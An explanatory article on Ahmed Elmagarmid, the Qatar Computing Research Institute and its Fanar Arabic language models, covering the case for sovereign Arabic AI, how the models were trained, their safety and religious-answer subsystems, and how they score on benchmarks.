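# Ahmed Elmagarmid, the Fanar language model and the case for sovereign Arabic AI

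## Who Elmagarmid is and what he argues

Ahmed Elmagarmid is a computer scientist and the head of the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) in Doha. QCRI built Fanar, a family of AI models for Arabic. The Qatari government sponsors Fanar, and the country's prime minister launched it in December 2024. Elmagarmid argues that Arabic speakers need their own AI, which should learn from Arabic material, respect Arab and Islamic norms, and let institutions keep their data to themselves. Fanar's backers call it "sovereign AI", a term for AI that a country can build, run and govern itself. People who use the term disagree about how much of the system must be made in the country.

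Fanar's core is a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. ChatGPT uses the same kind of model. Developers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and measure the training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The big American models can already write Arabic, so the case for Fanar has to depend on how well they write it, whose norms their answers reflect, and where users' data goes.

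### His posts and his institute

Elmagarmid made his career in databases. He received his doctorate from Ohio State University in 1985 and taught for 22 years at Purdue University in Indiana, where he is now an emeritus professor. *Prof. Ahmed Elmagarmid*, a short profile from Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, lists his specialities as database technology, data integration and data quality. He also worked as a chief scientist at Hewlett-Packard. According to *Dr. Ahmed Elmagarmid*, his staff page at Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU), he founded QCRI in 2010 and has run it since.

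Elmagarmid may not run QCRI much longer. HBKU still listed him as executive director in June 2026, but it has also advertised the job. The vacancy notice, HBKU's *Executive Director*, closes on 22 September 2026 and requires the new director to be ready to start in March 2027. The university does not appear to have named a successor. In April 2026 the Amir, Qatar's ruler, made Elmagarmid deputy chairman of the board of the Qatar Innovation and Scientific Research Foundation, according to Qatar News Agency's *HH The Amir Issues Amiri Decision Establishing Board of Directors* (2026). Board members serve for four years, so he would still have a role in Qatari science policy if he left QCRI.

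"Vice-chair" seems a more accurate title for Elmagarmid's role on the national AI committee than "co-chair", the title given in the biography published with his *AI Beyond the Hype* (2024), a talk at an event for Muslim researchers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Under the Cabinet's draft decision, summarised in Qatar Tribune's *Cabinet okays decision to set up Artificial Intelligence Committee*, a ministry representative heads the committee and a QCRI representative is vice-president. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) names Hassan Jassim Al Sayed as chairman in its *Artificial Intelligence Committee*. The committee may not keep its present role, since the Cabinet has approved a draft resolution for a separate national centre, according to The Peninsula's *Qatar Cabinet approves draft resolution establishing National Center for Artificial Intelligence*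 (2025).

QCRI is a national research institute inside HBKU. HBKU says that Qatar Foundation, a private non-profit, set it up in 2010 to do applied computing research for Qatar's government, industry and society. Its four groups work on Arabic language technology, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence and research engineering. Elmagarmid puts its staff at more than 100 engineers and researchers. QCRI has also advised the state, and in 2019 it published a blueprint for a national AI strategy.

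Fanar is publicly funded. According to HBKU's account of the launch, the project began as research within QCRI, and the ministry later adopted and supported it. QCRI's *Fanar GenAI Platform* also states that the government sponsors the model through MCIT. Neither the university nor the government said how much that support was worth when they announced the launch. HBKU expects QCRI's next director to find diverse sources of funding and increase the share that comes from outside, so the institute evidently does not expect its present backers to provide all its funding.

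The institute had worked on Arabic for years before it trained a chatbot. Its best-known product is Farasa, a set of tools for processing Arabic text. One of them adds the short-vowel marks that Arabic writers normally leave out, which a machine needs to tell apart words with the same spelling. HBKU's *Prize awarded for “Computerizing the Arabic Language”* lists other tools: QATS for speech recognition, Shaheen for translation between Arabic and English, Asad for analysing social media posts, and Tanbih for detecting misinformation and harmful content in the news. Some of these tools handle spoken dialects as well as Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language that Arab countries share. The team won a 2023 award for this work from the King Salman Global Academy for the Arabic Language. Elmagarmid, who accepted the award, said that "language is the soul of the people."

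### What Elmagarmid has said about Fanar

Readers have to piece his case together from one- or two-sentence remarks like that one, most of which he made to reporters or for press releases when a version of Fanar came out.

The first dates from May 2024, when the ministry presented the project at the Qatar Economic Forum. In MCIT's *HE the Minister* (2024), Elmagarmid said that the partners would gather Arabic data that capture the heritage and traditions of the Qatari people, and that QCRI wanted to use its knowledge for "the protection and growth of our mother tongue" as AI spreads. He argued for preserving the language and did not compare Fanar with foreign systems. The minister, Mohammed bin Ali Al Mannai, did draw a comparison, citing a "considerable gap" between Arabic and English in how well generative AI grasps context and in the precision and depth of what it writes. He also promised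 that Fanar would protect Arab culture from harm.

By Fanar's launch in December 2024, Elmagarmid was saying more about who it was for. *Fanar aims to bolster global prominence of Arabic language in AI technologies* (John, 2024), a report in the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula, quotes him telling a panel, "We are not trying to create a ChatGPT type in Fanar." He called it a specialised model for a niche, Arabic-speaking internet users in the Middle East, whom "the internet has left out a little bit" in content and social media. He does claim, then, that Arabic speakers are underserved online, but he puts it mildly and gives no numbers.

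He made the claim about culture in an interview with the newspaper at the same event. Fanar learns from Qatari, Arabic and Islamic material, he said, "and as such the answers you will get are sensitive to our culture". Researchers call this cultural alignment, the fit between a model's answers and the norms and values of the people it serves. His "as such" implies that the sensitivity follows from the training material. That material does shape a model's answers, but so do the model the developers start from and the later training that teaches it how to answer. Training on Arabic documents makes culturally fitting answers more likely, but only tests on the finished model can show whether it gives them.

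Elmagarmid's published remarks don't address whose culture "ours" is. He spoke of Qatari heritage, Arab culture and the Islamic context as though they were one thing. There are hundreds of millions of Arabic speakers. Many are not Muslim or not observant, and a Moroccan and a Qatari may want different answers to a question about family life. A model that suits Doha's norms could also seem foreign to some of them.

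In the newspaper interview, Elmagarmid also said of Fanar that "most of the technology that we used was technology that we developed ourselves". He said QCRI has a department for Arabic language technologies, covering translation, transcription and speech, and he may well have meant these components and the team's methods. It is unclear from his statement who built the language model at the centre of Fanar.

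The demand for privacy came a year later, with the second version of Fanar. In December 2025 he told the state-run Qatar News Agency that Fanar stands out most for being "a national, sovereign model". The agency's report, *QRCI Executive Director to QNA*, paraphrases him throughout, so the quoted words are the agency's. He argued that an organisation can run Fanar inside a fully closed system, where nobody outside sees the data, and can therefore use AI on sensitive material without exposing it. He said many global models "may be more powerful" but do not offer such a closed environment. He also repeated the cultural point, saying that the new version covers the dialects more deeply and keeps its answers in line with local traditions and identity.

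When staff at a ministry or hospital paste a file into a chatbot that runs on a foreign company's servers, the file leaves the institution, and the company's terms and the laws of its home country then govern what may happen to it. The institution gives up data sovereignty, which is control over where its data are held and who can use them. It can regain that control by running a model on its own machines (on-premises deployment).

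However, the protection comes from where the model runs and has little to do with its language or country of origin. A French or Chinese model installed on the same machines would also keep the files in the building. Someone who uses Fanar through its public chat page still sends their questions to a server that somebody else operates. Elmagarmid's privacy argument is therefore strongest for organisations that have secrets to keep and can run their own installation. It gives an ordinary user in Cairo or Amman much less reason to choose Fanar.

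Elmagarmid's concession about power is notable because he heads the project and was speaking at its launch. Together with his remark about the niche, it makes a more modest case than the official publicity does. He is asking institutions to accept what may be a weaker general model in return for privacy and a better cultural fit. That is reasonable if the model is only slightly less capable at the work they need done, and if the cultural fit is real. He was less restrained with The Peninsula at the same event. John (2025), in *Fanar 2.0 a major leap in Arabic AI technology*, reported that he called the new version larger, "agentic" (able to carry out tasks in several steps) and a "big departure" from the first. He also said that work had begun on Fanar 3.0, which was due for release in December 2026.

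His most recent statement on the subject appeared in February 2026 in HBKU's *Fanar 2.0 strengthens Arabic-language AI through deeper intelligence and advanced bilingual reasoning*. In it he talks about expanding Fanar's impact "across the Arab world", the ethical adoption of AI, and the university's service to national priorities. The intended audience has grown from the Qatari people in the first announcement to the whole region, but the argument has not changed. In the text around his quotation, the university itself credits Fanar with "amplifying digital sovereignty".

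Elmagarmid has said very little about the worry that Qatar relies on foreign companies for a technology it cannot do without, though people around him have said a good deal. He comes closest in HBKU's *Research at QCRI*, where he says in general terms that "growing our national computing and technology capacity is crucial" to a knowledge-based economy. He does not discuss what would happen if an American firm cut off service or raised its prices, or which parts of Fanar Qatar would still have to buy abroad. The boast that QCRI created the first "fully homegrown" Arabic language model is Qatar Foundation's, made in its profile of him, *Keeping Arabic Alive and Thriving in the Digital Age*. He may have gone further in his NeurIPS talk, subtitled "Building a Sustainable Tech Future in Qatar", but the organisers published no abstract.

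### What Darwish and Eltabakh add

Two of his colleagues, Fanar team consultant Kareem Darwish and QCRI principal scientist Mohamed Eltabakh, have made the argument about dependence under their own names. Both work on the product they recommend, and the institute they work for gains standing and funding from its success, so their statements are best read as advocacy by people who know the subject well.

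Darwish (2025), in *Why We Need Arabic Language Models*, argues that reliance on foreign models raises questions of "cultural sovereignty, technological independence, and national identity". He reasons that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini learn mostly from English and other Western text, so they take on the assumptions of the places that text comes from. He adds that these models can shape opinion because so many people use them, and that on sensitive subjects they may sideline Arab values or give vague answers. His examples of such subjects are social relationships and political debates, but he quotes no model's answers. Vague answers about a political dispute are also weak evidence of a Western slant, since companies train their chatbots to be cautious with users everywhere.

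Darwish's second complaint is more practical. Without strong Arabic models, developers in the region have to build on tools that handle the language and its dialects poorly, which makes their own products worse. This kind of dependence would ease if foreign companies got better at Arabic. Such improvement would not remove the fear that a supplier might withdraw its tools, but Darwish does not develop that concern.

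Eltabakh argues more strongly for ownership. "Complete reliance on Western technology reduces us to mere consumers," he told a Qatar Foundation conference on the Arabic language, in The Peninsula's *AI tool 'Fanar' aims to protect Arabic language in digital world* (2025). He wants Arabs to create the technology and own the tools, and he counts the training of local experts among the gains, which Qatar would keep even if Fanar fell behind. He also argues that whoever owns the technology owns freedom of expression, and cites the silencing of dissenting voices over the Palestinian crisis. If he is right, the point applies to Fanar's owners as well. A government that sponsors a model has a say over what the model will discuss, and Arabic speakers who distrust Silicon Valley's judgement don't automatically have a reason to trust the Qatari government's.

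People outside QCRI share part of this worry. Mekki Habib, a robotics professor at the American University in Cairo, told Nature Asia that if English dominates a model's training, its answers will be "filtered through a Western lens rather than an Arab one".

Eltabakh's evidence that Arabic speakers are underserved is the small share of online content in their language. Citing unnamed studies, he said that English makes up about 50% of the world's digital content and Arabic no more than 0.5%. At a 2026 event described in Web Summit Qatar's *Unlocking Arabic intelligence from data to the future of AI*, Ms Al Hassan of the company Arabic AI put Arabic at 4% of the internet, at least eight times Eltabakh's figure. Her company also has a stake in the matter, since it sells Arabic models. Such estimates depend on what one counts, such as websites, pages, the volume of text or social media posts,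 and neither speaker explained how their figure was calculated.

Al Hassan also put the number of Arabic speakers at 420 million, roughly 5% of the world's population. If 4% of online content is in Arabic, its share is not far below its speakers' share of the population. At 0.5%, Arabic has about a tenth of the content that its number of speakers would suggest. The two estimates are too far apart to establish how underrepresented Arabic is online. English is far ahead on either estimate, so a model trained on whatever is on the web will be trained on much more English than Arabic.

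Scarcity of Arabic text is also a problem for Fanar, which has to learn from much the same web as its foreign competitors. Darwish acknowledges that QCRI trained the model on more than half a trillion Arabic words, which is modest beside the trillions of tokens used to train global models, and that the quality of the text varies widely. (One Arabic word often makes several tokens, so the gap is somewhat narrower than these figures suggest.) Training is also expensive. By his estimate, training a model of 7 billion parameters on a trillion words takes more than 220 of Nvidia's H100 chips over a month, which most research institutions in the Arab world cannot afford. The Fanar team therefore built small models, of 7 and 9 billion parameters, and concentrated on better data and more efficient training.

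## How Fanar was built

QCRI started the Fanar project in November 2023, according to Hamad Bin Khalifa University's research listing *Fanar Arabic-Centric Large Language Model*. The first version came out at an AI summit in Doha on 10 December 2024, with two language models, Fanar Star and Fanar Prime. Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) explained how they built the models in *Fanar An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform*, a technical paper released in January 2025. Its authors include Elmagarmid, Darwish and Eltabakh.

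### Fanar Star and Fanar Prime

Fanar Star has 7.1 billion parameters. QCRI trained it from scratch, starting with random parameter values, so everything it learned in this first training came from text the team had chosen. That text came to about a trillion tokens: 513 billion of English, 410 billion of Arabic and 102 billion of computer code.

The team trained Star on more English than Arabic because it had too little Arabic text, especially on technical subjects, and also wanted the model to work well in English. It first tried several mixtures on small models of a billion parameters. A mixture with 70% Arabic and 20% English raised the score on an Arabic test by two points but lowered the English score by six. The team decided that the gain in Arabic was not worth the loss in English, so it started Star on a mixture that was half English and later raised the Arabic share to half.

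Because a trillion tokens is not much by current standards, the team planned to train Star on the text four times. After two passes, it removed the least educational fifth. The version described in the paper had completed three passes, followed by a "cool-down" on 100 billion tokens of better text, during which the adjustments to the parameters shrank to zero. In total, Star processed about 3 trillion tokens, most of them repeats. The cool-down text included Wikipedia facts that the team had rewritten as multiple-choice questions "to boost benchmarking capability". Training on such questions can raise a model's test scores without making it better in conversation.

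Fanar Prime began as Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with open weights, meaning anyone can download and modify its parameters. Google had already trained it on 8 trillion tokens, partly by having it imitate a larger, unnamed model. QCRI first removed about half of Gemma's vocabulary, which cut the model from 9.2 to 8.78 billion parameters. The team then trained the model further on QCRI's own text, a method known as continual pre-training. They adjusted Prime's parameters in much smaller steps than Star's, since large steps would have overwritten what Gemma had already learned.

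The paper's summary describes both models as trained on the same trillion-token collection, but the version of Prime that the team tested had processed only about 650 billion of those tokens. They make up less than a tenth of all the text behind the model, and the Arabic tokens among them make up about 3% of that total. Google has published few details about the other 8 trillion tokens. Elmagarmid's statement that Fanar learns from Qatari, Arabic and Islamic material therefore describes Prime poorly.

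### Collecting and cleaning the Arabic

About three-quarters of the Arabic text came from QCRI's own crawl of the web. Another 12%, or 49 billion tokens, was text the team had machine-translated from English, mainly books, scientific papers and encyclopaedia articles. Qatar's Government Communications Office, in *His Excellency the Prime Minister unveils Fanar, a breakthrough in Arabic AI*, lists five national contributors of text: the Ministry of Endowments and Islamic Affairs, the national library, Al Jazeera, Qatar University and the Arab Center for Research and Policy Studies. Most of their text was probably news and books, which together make up about a tenth of the Arabic, so it can't amount to much, though it may be better written than the average web page.

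Web text contains a lot of advertising and junk, and the usual rules for removing it suit English. One common rule drops any page with fewer than three paragraphs of at least 200 characters, but Abbas and colleagues show a good Arabic article that fails it. To set their own limits, they sorted documents into ten bands by their score on each measure of quality, such as the share of words that are not repeats, then read a hundred documents from each band and chose a cutoff.

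Further filters removed offensive and adult pages, and text to which a simple statistical model of Arabic assigned a very low probability. The team also used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to grade a million pages for educational value. They trained a smaller classifier on those grades, which was right about 70% of the time and discarded roughly a fifth of the text. Finally, the team removed duplicates, a problem on which the paper cites Elmagarmid's own 2006 work.

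Arabic's many forms were harder to deal with. Arabic speakers grow up speaking dialects rather than Modern Standard Arabic. These dialects have no standard spelling and can differ so much that speakers from different regions do not understand each other. A model that learns mostly from formal Arabic may have trouble with the way people type to a chatbot. The team machine-translated some material into dialect for its tests and bought dialect conversations from a vendor for later training.

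### Splitting Arabic words into tokens

Byte-pair encoding, the usual way of making tokens, starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair. It works well for English, which mostly builds words by adding endings, as in "book" and "books". Arabic also changes the inside of the word. The root k-t-b gives *kitab* (book), *kutub* (books), *katib* (writer) and *maktaba* (library). Byte-pair encoding often splits such words into pieces that don't match their meaningful parts. In the team's example, one piece of *al-Rahman* ("the Merciful") is the unrelated word *min* ("from"), and the model has to learn that it doesn't mean "from" there.

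QCRI's version, MorphBPE, divides each word into its meaningful parts and then never joins characters across those divisions. In the team's trials, models using it learned faster than models using the standard method with a vocabulary of the same size. QCRI has filed a provisional US patent application for it. MorphBPE keeps prefixes and endings apart from the stem, but it does not by itself link *kitab* to *kutub*, which differ inside the stem. Only Star used it, because Prime kept what remained of Gemma's vocabulary.

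### Teaching the models to answer

A model that has had only this general training continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. QCRI therefore trained both models on examples of instructions with good answers. It then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely.

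The team had few good Arabic examples to train on. It collected about 2.5 million instructions and conversations in Arabic and English, mostly by filtering public English collections and translating them, partly with Google Translate. The translations kept English names, places and customs, so when users asked in Arabic for a story, the model tended to give the characters English names. The team fixed this with 30,000 rewritten answers.

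To teach the models Arab norms more generally, Abbas and colleagues needed many more examples, but they report that their own models at this stage "lacked the cultural awareness necessary" to write them. They instead instructed larger open models from abroad to write answers that suited Arab culture and religion, producing nearly a million examples in Arabic and English. They used Llama 3.1, the largest open model from the American company Meta, to select the answers that were good enough.

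This counts against Elmagarmid's "as such", because the team itself reports that the Arabic text was not enough and that much of the sensitivity came from deliberate later training with the help of foreign models. QCRI wrote the instructions for those models, so it still decided which norms they should follow.

The team also checked whether Llama was a fair judge of Arabic answers. It showed five or six people two answers to each of about 700 prompts, and they agreed with Llama's choice about 87% of the time. That figure covers prompts of all kinds, so it is weak evidence of how well an American model judges delicate questions of Arab culture. The team relied on human annotators for those questions.

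In the finished system, a program called the orchestrator routes each request. It passes speech and translation requests straight to the models for those tasks. Other requests go through a safety filter and then to a classifier, which sorts them by topic. Prime, which began as a Google model, gets mathematics, science, coding and reasoning. Questions about Islam go to a system that looks up answers on approved religious websites, and requests for pictures go to an image model. Everything else, including everyday conversation, goes to Star, which QCRI trained from scratch and which handles most of the traffic.

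### What the training cost

Darwish's estimate of more than 220 H100 chips for over a month can be compared with a common rule of thumb. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. With his figures of 7 billion parameters and a trillion words, at one token a word, that comes to 6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion, or 4.2 × 10²² operations.

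An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic that training uses. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and each other, so 40% of that speed is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, 220 chips would finish in five and a half days. Darwish's figure is more than five times as high.

| What the model is trained on | Tokens processed | Days on 220 chips at 40% of top speed | Days at 30% |
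|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion tokens, once | 1 trillion | 5.5 | 7 |
| A trillion words of two tokens each, once | 2 trillion | 11 | 15 |
| Star's text, as far as the 2025 paper | 3 trillion | 17 | 22 |
| Star's text, all four planned passes | 4 trillion | 22 | 29 |

Splitting words into tokens accounts for some of the gap, but repeated passes over the data probably account for more. Four passes at 30% of top speed take 29 days, and a few interruptions would bring that to over a month. Darwish was most likely describing how long Star's whole training schedule would take and using "words" loosely for tokens. He seems to do the same when he says Fanar's Arabic data exceeds half a trillion words, since the team's paper counts 410 billion Arabic tokens and a text cannot have more words than tokens. His estimate is about right for a project like Star but several times too high for a single pass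 through a trillion words.

The same rule shows why QCRI liked starting from Gemma. Training Prime on 650 billion tokens took only about a quarter of the computing that Star needed, yet the team found Prime better at mathematics, reasoning and code.

### Fanar 2.0

QCRI launched Fanar 2.0 on 9 December 2025, and Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) described it the following March in *Fanar 2.0*. The team stopped training models from scratch and replaced both Star and Prime with a single model, Fanar-27B, which they built from Google's Gemma-3-27B.

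The team had 256 H100 chips and judged that this was too few to train a competitive model of this size from scratch. That seems right, because if such a model needed 8 trillion tokens, as many as Google used for the much smaller Gemma-2-9B, training would have occupied all the chips for nearly five months. Continual pre-training took about 75,000 chip-hours, or 12 days on all 256. This is about four times what the rule of thumb gives for the final runs, perhaps because the total includes trials.

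The team trained three variants of Gemma, the first on 50 billion tokens of the best material from Fanar 1.0, the second on 70 billion that included educational web pages, and the third on 30 billion that were mostly English text alongside Arabic translations. It then averaged the three models' parameters, weighting the first at 60% and the others at 20% each. On the team's tests, the averaged model did better in Arabic than any of the three.

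Abbas and colleagues cite about 120 billion training tokens, an eighth of what Fanar 1.0 used, as proof that quality matters more than quantity. Their results table lists about 166 billion, the total for the three averaged models once short finishing runs are included. They also measure Fanar-27B's progress against Prime, which had processed 650 billion tokens, so the relevant ratio is about four to one. Fanar-27B is three times Prime's size and started from a newer Google model. Better text may well have helped, but these figures can't separate its effect from those of the larger size and newer starting model.

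Like most recent models, Fanar-27B can work through a problem in writing before it answers. The team first tried translating English examples of such reasoning, but the results mixed Arabic and English. It then had Alibaba's Qwen models reason in Arabic from the start, by starting each reply for them with an Arabic phrase meaning roughly "OK, let me try to work this out". A larger model compared the final answers with known solutions, and the team kept only the examples with correct answers, though this did not check every step of the reasoning.

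"Selective thinking" means that the model can either write out its reasoning or leave that part of the reply empty. Reasoning is on by default, and developers can switch it off when they need a short answer in a fixed format. Fanar-27B can also use other programs as tools, including ten of Fanar's own, to translate a text, make an image or look up a religious source, and it can combine several in one task. This is what Elmagarmid meant when he called the new version "agentic".

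The team also took answers that users had disliked from the public service's logs, wrote better ones and trained the model to prefer them. This is a good way to find real cultural mistakes, but it means that QCRI keeps and studies at least some of what people type into the public version. Elmagarmid recommends a different, closed system to institutions.

Fanar 2.0 also has separate models for other tasks:

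- Aura recognises and produces speech, and can transcribe recordings that last for hours.
- Oryx makes images and answers questions about pictures and video. The part that answers questions started as an Alibaba model.
- FanarShaheen translates between Arabic and English, and started as Meta's Llama 3.
- Fanar-Diwan writes classical Arabic poetry, and started as an older Arabic model, AraGPT2.

A smaller model, FanarGuard, checks what goes in and out for safety and cultural fit.

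Elmagarmid promised Fanar 3.0 for December 2026. No launch had been reported by 5 December, but both earlier versions came out on the 9th or 10th of the month.

### Wrong figures in the press

Official descriptions of both versions of Fanar contain the same mistake. At the first launch, Qatar's Government Communications Office wrote that Fanar had a database of over 300 billion words and "more than one trillion Arabic syllables". HBKU called the syllables "phonetic segments". Both phrases are probably mistranslations of "tokens", which are not units of sound. About 60% of the trillion is also English and code rather than Arabic.

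A year later, Qatar News Agency repeated the trillion phonetic segments in its report on Fanar 2.0 and said the new model had seven billion parameters, the size of Star, which QCRI had just replaced. John gave the same wrong size in The Peninsula, a few paragraphs after quoting Eltabakh's correct figure of 27 billion. The reports seem to have copied the 2024 launch text. Middle East AI News' *Qatar announces Fanar 2.0 Arabic AI model* (2025) gives the right size but repeats the phonetic segments.

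### Was it the first homegrown Arabic model?

Qatar Foundation's claim that QCRI created the first "fully homegrown" Arabic language model is wrong on "first" and mostly wrong on "fully". The United Arab Emirates already had Jais, which dates from 2023. QCRI's researchers knew Jais well, since they tested their filtering rules against the ones its developers had used. Darwish lists Jais and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM with Fanar as similar Arab projects. Jais is still in development. In October, Arafa (2026) reported in *Talking your language* on its third version, from a university and a company in Abu Dhabi.

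Star has the best claim to be homegrown. QCRI trained it from scratch, wrote its tokenizer and gathered its Arabic text, but its design follows the American models OLMo and Llama, and QCRI used foreign models to help teach it how to answer. According to Middle East AI News' *Qatar launches Fanar sovereign large language model*, Google Cloud was the project's "key Technology Provider". Prime and Fanar-27B are not homegrown in this sense. A definition loose enough to include them would also include Jais, which came first.

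HBKU has since called Fanar "Qatar's first Arabic generative AI platform", a much easier claim to defend. Elmagarmid's remark that QCRI developed "most of the technology" itself is fair for the first version, apart from Prime, but harder to defend for Fanar 2.0, whose central model started out as a Google model.

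## Does Fanar serve Arabic speakers better than foreign models?

Fanar's central model started out as a Google model, so any advantage it has over foreign models must come from what QCRI added. Much of QCRI's work focused on culture. Naous and colleagues had found in *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023) that language models tended to fall back on Western defaults even when writing in Arabic, and QCRI set out to fix this. The models tested in that paper are now long out of date.

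### A filter for cultural fit

Fanar 2.0 checks its answers with a filter called FanarGuard before users see them. In *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) describe how they built the filter to read a question together with its answer and score the answer from 1 to 5 for harmlessness and for cultural fit. The two scores are separate because an answer can be safe and still offend. For example, a model asked whether it is all right to eat frog meat might reply that it is safe and a delicacy, ignoring dietary rules that many Arabs follow. Whoever runs the filter sets the scores below which it blocks an answer.

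To decide what the filter should learn, the team searched Fanar's chat logs for answers that users had flagged as inconsistent with Arab norms. It sorted the complaints into themes and added more of its own, for a final list of 27 topics, including polygamy, male guardianship, abortion, apostasy, secularism and homosexuality. The team then had language models write questions on these topics and answer them under two sets of instructions. The first was to respect Arab and Middle Eastern values, including Islamic, Christian and Jewish principles. The second was to reflect "contemporary Western liberal democratic values". The team used Google Translate to translate the results into Arabic.

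AI models also did the marking. The team used four foreign models, two from Alibaba, one from Google and one from the Canadian company Cohere, and kept the lowest score any of them gave for cultural fit. FanarGuard therefore learned Arab norms from foreign models' scores, although QCRI wrote the marking guide.

Three people, two in Egypt and one in Sudan, rated 1,448 test answers for cultural fit. FanarGuard's scores differed from the mean of the three ratings by 0.79 points on average, while each annotator's ratings differed from the mean of the other two by 0.80. Fatehkia and colleagues conclude that the filter agrees with people slightly better than people agree with each other. However, a mean of three ratings varies less than a mean of two, so the filter's target was easier to match. On intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency that reaches 1 when raters agree perfectly, the annotators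 scored 0.64 and the filter 0.54.

One of the foreign judges, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, did almost as well as FanarGuard using only written instructions (0.80 points and 0.52). FanarGuard's main advantage is its smaller size. With about 4 billion parameters against Qwen's 72 billion, it needs little enough computing power to check answers as Fanar produces them.

The case for FanarGuard as an ordinary safety filter in Arabic is stronger. The team translated five English safety tests into Arabic and compared filters on F1, a score out of 1 that accounts for both missed harmful answers and false alarms. WildGuard, a filter made for English, scored 0.86 in English but 0.57 in Arabic, while FanarGuard scored 0.83 in English and 0.82 in Arabic. PolyGuard, a multilingual filter twice FanarGuard's size, did about as well in Arabic.

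### Answering questions about Islam

For religious questions, Fanar 1.0 used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the language model answers from passages that the system has looked up (Abbas and colleagues, 2025). This works for many questions, but it is risky when the user wants the exact words of a verse, which a language model may paraphrase, or when the answer depends on arithmetic. Fanar 2.0 therefore replaces this method with Fanar-Sadiq, which sends different kinds of question to different tools. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) lists "What is the ruling on music in Islam?" among its sample questions.

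A small classifier first checks whether the question is about Islam, with about 94% accuracy. A language model then sorts the question into one of nine types, in this case a request for a legal ruling. The system then turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for documents with similar numbers. The documents include the Quran, hadith (reports of what the Prophet said and did), works of Islamic law and modern fatwas.

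The system normally passes the 12 closest matches to Fanar. Fanar is instructed to state the scope of the ruling, separate the ruling from the evidence, tag its sources and express uncertainty where those sources conflict. If the answer needs a verse, the model fetches the exact text from a database. A program then turns the tags into a list of references that the user can check.

Another sample question is how much zakat, the yearly alms that Islam requires, is due on 100 grams of gold. The language model only picks out the figures, and ordinary code calculates the amount. Zakat is due on wealth above the value of 85 grams of gold or 595 grams of silver, whichever is lower. Someone with 100 grams of gold is above that threshold whatever the prices of gold and silver, and owes 2.5%, or the value of 2.5 grams.

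On five tests of Islamic knowledge and values, Fanar-Sadiq averaged 76.5%, just behind OpenAI's GPT-5 (77.1%) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (79.6%). It had a clear lead on only one, IslamicFaithQA, which is designed to catch models inventing answers, where it scored 65.4% against Gemini's 56.6%. QCRI researchers helped write that test, and the foreign models had to answer without search or documents. The result is good evidence that looking things up helps, but GPT-5 with the same sources might do as well or better. On multiple-choice questions about inheritance, Fanar-Sadiq scored 72.2% against Gemini's 94.5%, even though it has a calculator for working out inheritance shares. The team suspects that it often calculates the right shares and then picks the wrong option.

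Some of Fanar-Sadiq's apparent gain over the plain language model is also doubtful. On the Islamic questions in the PalmX test, the paper gives Fanar-27B 72.5% on its own and 85.5% with Fanar-Sadiq, but QCRI's main report on Fanar 2.0 gives the same model 85.4% on its own. Differences in how the two teams ran it could account for the whole improvement on this test.

### QCRI's own scores

In that main report, Abbas and colleagues compare Fanar-27B with Fanar 1.0 and eight other open models, but not with any GPT, Gemini or Claude model. The most informative comparison is with Gemma 3, because Google made it from the same base model that QCRI used. The table also shows the much larger Jais 2, the second version of the Emirati model.

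| Test | Fanar 1.0 (9B) | Fanar 2.0 (27B) | Gemma 3 (27B) | Jais 2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School and university exams (ArabicMMLU) | 67.4 | 74.7 | 72.2 | 79.0 |
| Reading comprehension, including dialects (Belebele) | 83.3 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Arab culture and values (ACVA) | 79.7 | 82.7 | 80.2 | 76.3 |
| General Arab culture (PalmX) | 67.1 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 75.7 |
| QCRI's own rating of cultural fit | 3.86 | 4.32 | 3.34 | 3.30 |
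| Mathematics in English (MATH500) | not given | 81.0 | 88.6 | 70.2 |

Fanar 2.0 beats Fanar 1.0 on every Arabic test in the table, but Google deserves much of the credit. Its Gemma 3, the base model for Fanar 2.0, already scores well above Fanar 1.0 on the exam questions, so about two-thirds of the improvement there probably came from switching to this newer and larger model. QCRI produced most of the improvement on culture and values. The largest gap between Fanar and Gemma is on QCRI's own rating of cultural fit, where Fanar scored highest of all ten models. QCRI seems to have sacrificed some of the model's mathematical ability for these gains.

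QCRI ran its own cultural test after each stage of training and used weak results to plan further work, so a high score on it partly shows that the team met its own goals. The report also wrongly says that Fanar leads every category of Al-Mieyar, another QCRI test; its table shows Meta's Llama ahead on word structure, 77.2 to 67.7. On a separate grammar test, Saudi Arabia's ALLaM beat Fanar 2.0 by 51.3 to 46.9 with about a quarter of the parameters.

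The FanarGuard paper has the best evidence for Elmagarmid's claim about culture, because people rated the answers. The three annotators scored about 20% of the answers from Fanar 1.0 and ALLaM below 3, the middle of the scale. The share was 30% to 37% for the general-purpose models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3). Each model supplied about 250 answers, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the questions also came from conversations in which users had complained about Fanar's answers, which should have put Fanar at a disadvantage. Still, three annotators from two countries are a small sample of the Arab world, and GPT-4o is now several generations old.

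### How Fanar does in other people's tests

*Jais 3* (November 2026), a report by the developers of Jais, compares Fanar with current foreign systems. Every model answered in its own words, and an AI judge marked most of the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on exam questions and on two tests of everyday culture, one covering 13 Arab countries and the other six.

| Model | Exams (ArabicMMLU) | Culture, 13 countries (ArabCulture) | Culture, six countries (AraDiCE) |
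|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 1.0 (9B) | 65.8 | 77.3 | 67.0 |
| Fanar 2.0 (27B) | 66.3 | 34.2 | 55.9 |
| ALLaM (7B) | 71.2 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| Falcon-H1 (34B) | 73.7 | 79.7 | 75.4 |
| Jais 3 (7B) | 85.2 | 84.9 | 81.0 |
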